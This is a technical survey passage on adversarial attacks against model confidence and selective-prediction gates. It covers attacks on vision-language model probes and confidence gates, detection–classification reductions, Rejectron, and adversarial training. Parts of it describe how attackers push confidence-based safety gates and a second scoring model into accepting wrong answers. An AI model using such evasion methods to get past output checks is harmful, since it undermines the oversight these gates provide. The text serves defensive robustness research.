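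Averaging the model's stated confidence over several answers didn't stop the attack. On StrategyQA, selected synonyms lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence from 92.4% to 86.4% with one reasoned answer, and from 89.9% to 74.3% with the average of several. Part of the larger fall may be chance, because the samples vary and the attacker keeps wordings that happen to score low. Obadinma and Zhu report that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. They didn't use agreement between answers as the confidence score, so their results don't show how well it would withstand an attack.

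### The same answer with the opposite confidence

Separating an attacker's damage from a model's ordinary errors requires keeping the answers fixed. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (August 2026) kept them fixed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which tested models that answer written questions about pictures. The attacker knew the model's weights and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The researchers saved every altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image, generated the answer again, and rejected the picture if the answer differed by even one character.

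The experiments covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Each of the twelve combinations used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The experiments tested seven confidence scores, including the token probability and several probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Each score was evaluated by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

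On clean pictures, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the combination. Even without an attack, then, a wrong answer outranked a correct one in roughly a fifth to a quarter of pairs. After the attack, the median was at most 0.09 in every combination. The questions, the answers and their correctness hadn't changed, so the attack accounts for the whole difference. But AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so the experiment doesn't separate calibration errors caused by the attack from the models' ordinary ones.

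Those figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know this and instead treats high confidence on the clean picture as a sign that the answer is correct. This attacker lowers high confidence values and raises low ones. For the two confidence scores tested this way, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The better a confidence score works on clean pictures, the more it helps such an attacker. For example, completely reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.78 would lower the AUROC to 0.22.

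The attack has two ways to succeed. Some pairs of a correct and a wrong answer have identical text, such as "yes" to two different questions, and others don't. If w is the share of pairs with identical text, the AUROC under attack is

A = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_cross

where the two terms on the right are the AUROCs within each group. For pairs with the same text, what matters is how far the attacker can move each score. Suppose the correct "yes" has a confidence of 0.8, which the attacker can move anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and the wrong "yes" has 0.6, with a range from 0.4 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the attacker can put the wrong answer on top.

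Only one of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set stayed above 0.5. It was a probe on Molmo2-4B, with questions about whether an object is in the picture. Only 36% of its same-text pairs had overlapping ranges, and its AUROC was 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.52, hardly better than chance.

An attacker can keep the model's answer the same and still change the probabilities of the tokens that the model didn't choose. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how far the full set of token probabilities could move. With a limit of 0.2 nats of divergence at each position, 62% of the damage to one of the probes remained on average. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained. A probe's output can thus change a good deal while the model's output probabilities stay close to their clean values.

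The attack can make a safety check worse than no check. The researchers built a gate that accepted answers with confidence above a threshold, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. In the worst case, an attack aimed at the token probability made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 74% to 18%, on a set where accepting everything would have given 50%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, accepting every answer was better than using the gate in 8 of the 12 combinations. When the attack targeted the gate itself, accepting every answer was better in all 12.

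Training the probes to resist the attack made them worse on clean pictures. On one combination, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version scored 0.385 under attack, still worse than chance, and 0.629 on clean pictures. The researchers trained only the probes and did not test whether retraining the whole model would work better.

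A second, independently trained model also scored the answers. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on clean pictures and 0.571 on pictures made to attack the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's score, and to 0.287 when the attacker knew the second model's weights. A separate model offers some protection if the attacker can't query it and doesn't know its weights, but this one was weak even without an attack.

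The threat is greatest for models whose weights are public, because the attack needs gradients and the altered pictures didn't transfer well between models. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. When answers ran to dozens of tokens, the token probability still failed on all four models, but the main probes kept an AUROC of about 0.6 under attack on two of them. None of the properties examined, including model size and answer length, explained why those two models were more resistant.

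## Why is flagging an unreliable label about as hard as correcting it?

The attacks described so far defeated particular uncertainty scores, so a better score might still withstand them. Two general arguments suggest that such a score would be hard to find. First, a probability of being correct describes a population of inputs, and an attacker can change that population. Second, a system that reliably flags wrong labels can provably be used to correct them too, as long as the attacker's changes to the input are at most half as large.

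### The attacker chooses the population

Calibration depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose that a classifier gives a confidence of 0.95 to a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. It is right about 95% of the clean ones and 10% of the attacked ones. If attacked inputs make up a share r of the mixture, the share of correct labels is

(1 − r) · 0.95 + r · 0.10 = 0.95 − 0.85r

| Attacked share of the inputs with this confidence | Correct labels |
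|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |

No fixed score is calibrated for every row. A designer who expects half the inputs to be attacked could replace 0.95 with 0.525, but the new score would be far too low when there are no attacks. To choose the right score, the designer would need to know r, which the attacker sets and can change at any time.

The share r is the fraction of inputs with this confidence that are attacked, so it can be much larger than the fraction of all inputs that are attacked. Suppose that 1% of all inputs are attacked and that the attacker gives every one of them a confidence of 0.95. If a tenth of the clean inputs also have that confidence, r is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or 9.2%, and only 87.2% of the labels with that confidence are correct.

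An attacker may need only one error because, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*, they can send the same mislabeled input again and again. The paper tests this on SelectiveNet, the classifier with an extra output trained to reject inputs, using eight handwritten lowercase letters. For each letter, the researchers took one mislabeled example and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They report an error rate of 0.02% on clean letters and 76.78% on the attacked test set. Half of that set was unaltered, so the second figure presumably covers only the copies.

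In the formula, the share of correct labels at a given confidence doesn't depend on r if labels with that confidence are right as often on attacked inputs as on clean ones. A score that solves the problem this way would have to give low confidence to attacked inputs with wrong labels, which means detecting them. A system could instead always report the lower of the two accuracies, here 10%, which would be safe for any r but useless on clean inputs.

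### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, studies detectors, which he defines as classifiers that may reject an input instead of labeling it. Selective prediction with a threshold on an uncertainty score is a detector in this sense. A detector is robust at distance ε for a clean input x if it meets two conditions:

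- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within distance ε of x.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. The correct label of an altered input is the inherited one.

Detection looks easier than classification because a detector can reject an input without knowing the right label. But Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust at ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2. When the classifier receives an input x̂, which may have been altered, it proceeds as follows:

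1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The detector accepts x, so the search in step 2 always finds an accepted input x′ within ε/2 of x̂. This input may differ from x, but both are within ε/2 of x̂, so x′ is within ε of x. At that distance, every input that the detector accepts gets the correct label. The label of x′ is therefore correct, even though the classifier does not identify the original input.

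Suppose the detector is robust for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and the attacker changes one colour value from 120 to 124. The detector rejects the picture, so the classifier tries values from 120 to 128 and finds that the detector accepts 127. Since 127 is 7 levels from the original, the detector's label for it must be correct.

The classifier is robust at ε/2 on every clean input for which the detector is robust at ε. Its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

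Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, since the result is never a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. For example, 010 becomes 000.

A second construction does the reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if any input within ε/2 of it has a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. It has the correct label because the classifier is robust around x, and it has the same label as x̂ because the detector accepted x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore correct. But the detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean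 accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Together, the two results mean that allowing a classifier to reject inputs at most doubles the distance at which a given robust accuracy is possible, if we ignore computing time.

### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Most detector papers report how often the detector misses attacks and how often it rejects clean inputs, and he converted these figures into a lower bound:

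robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − miss rate − error rate on clean inputs

Raghuram and colleagues, for example, reported a detector for CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate of at most 20%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a clean error rate of 5%. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. By the theorem, a classifier should then exist with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

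The table shows this comparison and five others, for detectors by Feinman, Miller, Lee, Roth, Jha and their colleagues. Feinman's is the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

| Detector | Pictures and distance | ε | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
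| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

All but two of the 14 detectors, Roth's and Jha's, implied a more robust classifier than any then known. Tramèr describes these 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but Feinman's exceeded the best known classifier by only 7 percentage points, and another by only 2. Classifiers have since improved, but Lee's claim implies a robust accuracy of 81% at a perturbation limit of 10/255, while the most robust classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 kept only 74% at the smaller limit of 8/255.

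None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, so Tramèr thinks it more likely that their tests were too weak. Most of the papers used only fixed attacks, which don't take the detector into account. Raghuram and colleagues did try adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom could simply replace the digit with one from another class, so a low miss rate indicates that the attack was poor. Roth's and Jha's detectors pass the check, which makes their claims less surprising but doesn't show that the detectors work.

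In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) make a modest claim for a more recent detector, which was tested against attackers who knew its uncertainty score. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to judge its labels. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The system rejects an input if this score exceeds a threshold, which is set to reject about 5% of clean pictures.

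On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, about 57% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. With an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, about 96% did, but that limit permits larger changes overall, since altering every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1.74. For the 8/255 results, Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of 1 − 0.06 − 0.57 − 0.07, or about 30%. This implies a classifier with that robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr cites, so the claim is plausible.

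The verifier's training also illustrates how close flagging a label is to correcting it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train the verifier on attacked pictures with the original labels as targets, so it learns to correct the labels it is supposed to flag. They also used patterns of activity inside the classifier to produce harder training examples, but found that these mainly helped accuracy on clean pictures. Most of the improvement in detection came from training the verifier on attacks made against it.

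### What the reduction leaves open

Tramèr's theorem doesn't prove that reliable detection is impossible. The classifier it constructs is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches a ball of inputs for one that a neural network accepts, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one. A fast, reliable detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust at half the distance.

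Tramèr doubts this because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures, but much lower accuracy on attacked test pictures. His construction needs no training data beyond the detector's, so a very good detector would also yield a classifier that gets much more out of the same data. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether slow classifiers could be more robust than fast ones.

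*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof is for generative tasks, in which a system produces an output instead of choosing from a list of classes, but it provides some evidence about image classifiers. If something similar held for them, Tramèr's slow classifier might well be more robust than any fast one, and strong claims about detectors would be less suspicious.

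The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. If an attacker puts a small patch in the top left corner of a picture and another in the bottom right, each change is small, but a single patch covering both would have to cover nearly the whole picture. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to attacks like the patches on the stop sign.

### Guarantees from a batch of inputs

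The detectors in Tramèr's theorem evaluate each input separately. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a system can do better if it receives many unlabeled test inputs before rejecting any. Their guarantee holds however far the attacker changes an input.

In a simple case, a rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval and negative otherwise, and all the training examples are negative. The interval must then lie in one of the gaps between them, but the training data don't indicate which. If 200 test numbers fall in the same gap, the system should reject all 200, because they might all be positive. It would miss this cluster if it looked at one number at a time. If every other gap contains at most 5 test numbers, the system can label the numbers in those gaps negative and make at most 5 errors.

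Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this idea in an algorithm called Rejectron. It begins with a classifier h that labels every training example correctly, and a batch of test inputs that may include any number of altered ones. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Search for another classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
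2. If c disagrees with h on more than a share e of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and use h to label the inputs that remain.

The algorithm searches a fixed class of classifiers, and the proof assumes that this class contains the true labeling rule. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share e of the batch when the algorithm reached step 3, the search would have found the true rule or a classifier that disagreed with h even more, so the algorithm would not have stopped. So h is wrong on at most a share e of the batch.

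Rejectron also rejects few clean inputs. It never rejects a training example, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the wrong labels it gives and the clean inputs it would reject each amount to at most this share of the batch:

e = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

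The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, e is about 6%. But for the same n, the bound exceeds 100% once d is above about 2,800. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) note in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that standard bounds of this kind are ineffective for deep networks because the networks are so flexible.

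### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The training examples are clean, and the true labeling rule belongs to the chosen class.
- The same rule gives the correct labels of altered inputs, which may differ from the inherited labels that Tramèr uses.
- The system can wait for a large batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the required number of training examples and test inputs both grow in proportion to d/e².
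- An efficient procedure can find the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on any given data.

If the true rule isn't in the class, the guarantee weakens. When the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error rate and the share of rejected clean inputs are below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

The main drawback is that the system may abstain on many inputs. Rejectron rejects few unaltered inputs, but it may reject all the altered ones. If an attacker alters half the batch, the system may answer fewer than half of the inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no general limit on rejections is possible, because the test inputs may be nothing like the training data. An attacker who only wants to overwhelm human reviewers could therefore still succeed.

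The guarantee also doesn't give a probability for each label. It limits wrong labels as a share of the whole batch, and their share of the accepted inputs can be larger. If e = 6% and an attacker alters 90% of the batch, the system could accept only 10% of the inputs, mislabel 6% of the batch, and still meet the guarantee. In that case, 60% of the labels it gives would be wrong.

In a limited practical test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained one classifier to tell training letters from test letters and rejected the inputs that looked most like test letters. With a suitable threshold, this simplified method caught the repeated letters that SelectiveNet had accepted, while rejecting few clean ones. But thousands of near-identical copies are easy to recognize as a group, and the attacker didn't try to disguise them.

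Later work improved the bounds. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, let each wrong label cost 1 and each abstention cost a smaller amount α. Their algorithm considers every classifier that agrees with the training labels, and abstains so as to minimize the worst cost that any of them could imply. With probability 1 − δ, the average cost is at most

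α · (share of inputs altered) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The first term is the average loss the system would have if it abstained on exactly the altered inputs. With the same d, n and δ as before, the second term is 0.004. If α = 0.1 and 20% of the batch is altered, the average loss is at most 0.024.

Kalai and Kanade still assume that the true rule belongs to a simple class. They say that their algorithms aren't robust to small perturbations in the usual sense, but that they may abstain on the altered inputs instead of mislabeling them. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the idea behind Rejectron to test whether a set of inputs has changed in a way that harms the classifier.

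### Attacks that look like clean data

A batch helps only if a system can distinguish the altered inputs from clean ones. Głuch and colleagues prove that this isn't always possible. They construct a classification task using a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. In this task, an attacker can produce inputs that fool every defender with limited computing power. Such a defender can't tell these inputs from clean ones, so it can neither label them correctly nor know when to abstain.

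They also prove that this can't happen if the VC dimension is bounded. In that case, a defender can either label most of a batch correctly or detect that something is wrong with it, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This agrees with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender with quadratically less computing power than the attacker, such as a thousand steps against the attacker's million. The proof doesn't establish which applies to photographs. The task they constructed has cryptography built into it, and nobody has shown that recognizing cats and dogs is hard in the same way.

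## Does adversarial training produce trustworthy confidence?

Adversarial training is the most successful practical defence for photographs. It clearly helps classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, since the top models on the RobustBench leaderboard rely on it. Whether it also makes their confidence trustworthy depends on the training objective.

### What the training objective rewards

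Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on clean pictures. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss in each perturbation ball:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture x, f_θ is the network's output and y is the inherited label. For each batch of training pictures, the inner maximization uses PGD to find altered versions with a high loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to lower the loss on those versions. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

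The usual loss is −ln p_y, which depends only on the probability of the inherited label. Suppose a network that chooses among ten classes gives p_y = 0.3 on an altered picture. If one wrong class has the remaining 0.7, the network gives a wrong label with a confidence of 0.7. If the other nine classes share the 0.7 equally, the network gives the correct label with a confidence of 0.3. The loss is 1.20 in both cases. The objective has no term that compares the confidence of wrong labels with that of correct ones.

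The objective is smallest when p_y is close to 1 throughout the ball, so it rewards a classifier for giving the same confident output wherever the attacker moves the picture. A popular variant, TRADES, adds an explicit penalty for any difference between the outputs on the clean and altered pictures. A designer could instead want a classifier that becomes less confident as a picture moves away from the clean one.

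### Training confidence to fall

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) took this other approach in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They replaced the inherited label with a target that depends on the size of the change. With K classes, the target probabilities are

t(δ) = λ(δ) · (all probability on y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

λ falls from 1 on the clean picture, where the target is the ordinary label, to 0 at the edge of the ball, where every class gets the same probability. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target changes. With ρ = 10, ten classes and an ε of eight brightness levels, the target probability for the correct class is 1.00 on the clean picture, 0.34 after a change of one level, 0.15 after two and 0.10 after eight.

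The attack used in training searches for the altered picture on which some wrong class has the highest probability, so the network is trained on confident mistakes. Once trained, the system rejects any picture that it labels with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 99% of the clean pictures that it labels correctly. Setting it requires no adversarial examples.

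They trained only on small ℓ∞ changes and tested on attacks not used in training: larger ℓ∞ changes, changes limited by other distance measures, changes to a few pixels and changes to the picture's border. Because the system rejects low-confidence inputs, some attacks could succeed only by producing a confident mistake, so the tests included attacks that directly maximized confidence. With rejection allowed, the method was more robust to the new attacks than ordinary adversarial training and more accurate on clean pictures. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't specify how the network should behave outside the range of changes used in training, but a network trained to be uncertain at the edge of that range may stay uncertain beyond it.

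The drawback is that a tiny change can get a correctly labeled picture rejected, which is the goal of an underconfidence attack. There is therefore a tradeoff between stability under small changes and flagging adversarial examples.

### The argument that steady outputs protect the uncertainty

Most published robust classifiers are trained to keep their output steady. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this also protects the uncertainty, so that no separate defence is needed. They measure the uncertainty span, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest entropy that an attacker can reach in the ball:

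span(x) = max_δ H(f(x + δ)) − min_δ H(f(x + δ))

Attacks that raise the entropy, lower it, or selectively do both must all stay within this range, so a narrow range limits all of them.

Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Suppose that a share z of the inputs at some point belong to A, and the classifier gives A the probability α. The average loss without an attack is −z ln α − (1 − z) ln(1 − α), which is smallest at α = z, so ordinary training rewards calibrated probabilities. Now let an attacker lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The loss becomes

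−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

and is smallest at

α = z − β(2z − 1)

This equals (1 − 2β)z + 2β · ½, a mixture of the true probability and complete uncertainty. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output on the clean input is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes classifiers underconfident.

They expect the upper end of the span to be lower for a robust classifier. With two classes, an attack that changes the label has to cross the point of maximum entropy, and a robust classifier has fewer inputs on which this is possible. At the lower end, they argue that the entropy starts higher, so an attacker has to reduce it more to reach any given low value.

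The theorem is only about the clean input, though, and doesn't limit the span. In the example with z = 0.9, the attacker can move the probability of A down to 0.54 or up to 0.94. The label never changes, but the entropy can be anything from 0.23 to 0.69 nats, and 0.69 is almost the maximum. The derivation also treats β as fixed, although the training is meant to reduce it. For a picture that certainly belongs to one class, a perfectly robust network could be fully confident throughout the ball. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited to two classes and assumes training reaches an equilibrium, and they offer it as a guide for research rather than a final account.

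### Attacking the entropy of 23 robust classifiers

The experiments used 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 8 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, with 8,000 test images for each dataset. The attacker ran 150 steps of PGD, once to push the output towards full confidence in the predicted class and once to push it towards equal probabilities across classes. The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

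The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models, named after the first authors of the papers that introduced them. The last three columns give accuracy minus average confidence, so positive values mean underconfidence. (The printed formula has the two terms the other way round, but the reported signs fit this order.)

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Gap, clean | Gap, overconfidence attack | Gap, underconfidence attack |
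|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli (2022) | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Cui (2023) | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Peng (2023) | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Engstrom (2019) | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Xu (2023) | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

One other model had a span of 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark that figure as unreliable because the model's design is known to defeat gradient-based attacks. The remaining spans on CIFAR-10 were between 15% and 40% of the maximum entropy, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes. On ImageNet, the spans were between 1.35 and 2.27 nats, out of a maximum of 6.91.

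Robust accuracy was only loosely related to the reliable span. Addepalli's model had one of the lowest robust accuracies and the narrowest span, while Xu's model had a higher robust accuracy and the widest span.

Adversarial training can leave a model very underconfident. Peng's model labels 93% of clean pictures correctly, but its average confidence is only about 66%, a gap of 0.27. An overconfidence attack can therefore raise the average confidence without pushing it above the accuracy. After that attack, average confidence exceeded accuracy for 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models. Ledda and colleagues take the small number on CIFAR-10 as a sign of natural robustness. But the gap is an average over all labels, so accuracy can stay above average confidence even as the model becomes confident in its wrong labels.

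The figures don't show how much narrower the spans of robust models are, because no ordinary classifier went through the same test. The journal version adds a comparison for semantic segmentation, in which Ledda and colleagues found a mean span of 0.25 nats for an adversarially trained network and 2.64 for an ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. Attacks could reduce the ordinary network's uncertainty to zero or raise it above 2.5 on almost every picture. The two networks had different architectures, so training may not account for the whole gap, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by architecture alone.

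Another test mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures from classes that the models hadn't learned, and the attacker altered the unfamiliar pictures to lower the entropy of the models' predictions. Before the attack, six models separated ten new classes of everyday objects and animals from the familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. With changes of 8/255, five models fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and Xu's model fell to 0.35, which is worse than chance. The attack did less damage when the unfamiliar pictures were handwritten digits, but Cui's model had an AUROC of only 0.60 on these before the attack. Five of the six models kept some ability to recognize new objects, unlike the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues attacked, which ranked unfamiliar pictures as badly as possible on CIFAR-10.

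### When a narrow span is not enough

Narrowing a classifier's spans doesn't necessarily make its uncertainty more useful. Dividing all its logits by 100 makes every output nearly uniform and shrinks every span almost to zero, but changes neither the labels nor the robust accuracy. The attacker could still put the labels in the same misleading order as before.

The effect of the span on selective prediction depends on its size relative to the differences in entropy between pictures. Ledda and colleagues describe the clean entropies of Peng's model as spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats. Its mean span is 0.37 nats. If every picture had that span, divided in the same way between upward and downward movement, an attacker could swap the order of any two pictures whose entropies differed by less than 0.37 nats. With entropies spread evenly over 1.2 nats, that is about half of all pairs.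 This is only a rough estimate, since spans vary between pictures, but it shows that a span of 16% of the possible range can considerably damage selective prediction.

### Do more robust classifiers rank their errors better?

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) measured the ranking directly. The researchers trained classifiers with six existing methods and one of their own on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network architectures, four kinds of data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and three random seeds. Keeping these factors the same for every method matters because each can affect both robustness and uncertainty. The main attack was AutoAttack at 8/255.

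The table below shows results for CIFAR-10 with the larger architecture and basic augmentation. AT is ordinary adversarial training. AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, also perturbs the network's weights during training. IKL-AT resembles TRADES but measures the distance between outputs differently, and TRADES-EMFF adds Dirichlet outputs. EV-AT is the new method. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

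| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.63 | 0.868 | 0.975 | 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 53.57 | 0.851 | 0.966 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 52.92 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.35 | 0.801 | 0.932 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 0.857 | 0.970 | 10.70 |

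AUGRC, the average share of all inputs that get an accepted wrong label, combines accuracy with ranking. To separate them, pick two inputs at random and ask how often the first has a wrong label and is ranked as more certain than the second. If e is the error rate, both labels are wrong with probability e², and the first ranks higher half the time. With probability e(1 − e), the first is wrong and the second is correct, and the ranking fails with probability 1 − AUROC. Therefore

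AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

For IKL-AT, e is 0.438. The first term is 9.6% and would remain even with a perfect ranking. The second is 1.7%, and together they give the 11.27% in the table.

This explains a mismatch in the paper. Sournac and colleagues give IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as examples of methods with high accuracy under attack and a comparatively weak AUGRC, but in this setting the two have the lowest (best) AUGRC of the six existing methods because they make fewer errors. Their weakness appears in the AUROC. Ordinary adversarial training ranked its errors better than the five methods developed after it, on both clean and attacked images, despite having the second-lowest accuracy under attack.

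Averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT was more accurate than AT (69.90% against 68.05%) but had a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00% against 7.85%). Higher accuracy should have lowered the AUGRC, so IKL-AT's confidence scores must have been worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

For models trained with AugMix augmentation, Sournac and colleagues calculated the share of attacked inputs a system could answer with a 5% error rate among those answers. TRADES-AWP could answer 26%, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. Given their accuracies, these models could have answered between 53% and 58% if their confidence had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. The share can be this low even when AUROC is above 0.9, because a few very confident errors at the top of the ranking are enough to exceed the 5% limit.

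### Why AutoAttack flatters the ranking

All seven methods in the table have a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean pictures, which would be surprising if the attack had made the uncertainty estimates worse. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard code returns a picture unaltered when none of its attacks can change the label. The correctly labeled pictures are therefore clean ones, on which the classifier tends to be confident, while the wrongly labeled pictures are mostly altered.

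A plain PGD attack with 100 steps, which alters every picture, gave worse uncertainty results than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the strongest available test of accuracy and both attacks target only the label. For IKL-AT with the Cutout augmentation, AUGRC rose from 12.14% under AutoAttack to 14.06% under PGD. For AT, it rose from 12.20% to 15.54%. Averaged over the augmentations, IKL-AT still got about 60% of labels right under PGD, compared with 56% under AutoAttack.

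### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT is an attempt to train the labels and the uncertainty together. The network outputs a Dirichlet parameter α for each class, equal to 1 plus the non-negative evidence for that class. Dividing each α by their sum, S, gives the class probabilities, so evidence of (8, 0, 3) gives α = (9, 1, 4) and probabilities of 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29.

The loss on a clean picture is

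L_EV = −ln(α_y / S) + λ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The first term is the cross-entropy of the class probabilities, though the supplement lists a close variant of it in its settings. The second term penalizes evidence for wrong classes. It measures how far α̃, a copy of α without the evidence for the correct class, is from having no evidence. If the first class is correct in the example, α̃ is (1, 1, 4), and the penalty pushes the 4 towards 1.

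A further term handles the attack. Let η be the logarithms of the parameters α on the clean picture and η′ those on the altered one. The full objective is

L = L_EV + β · D(η, η′)

where D is the distance measure from IKL-AT and β is now a weight. The attack used in training searches for the change that makes D as large as possible, so it tries to distort the evidence instead of the label. EV-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation.

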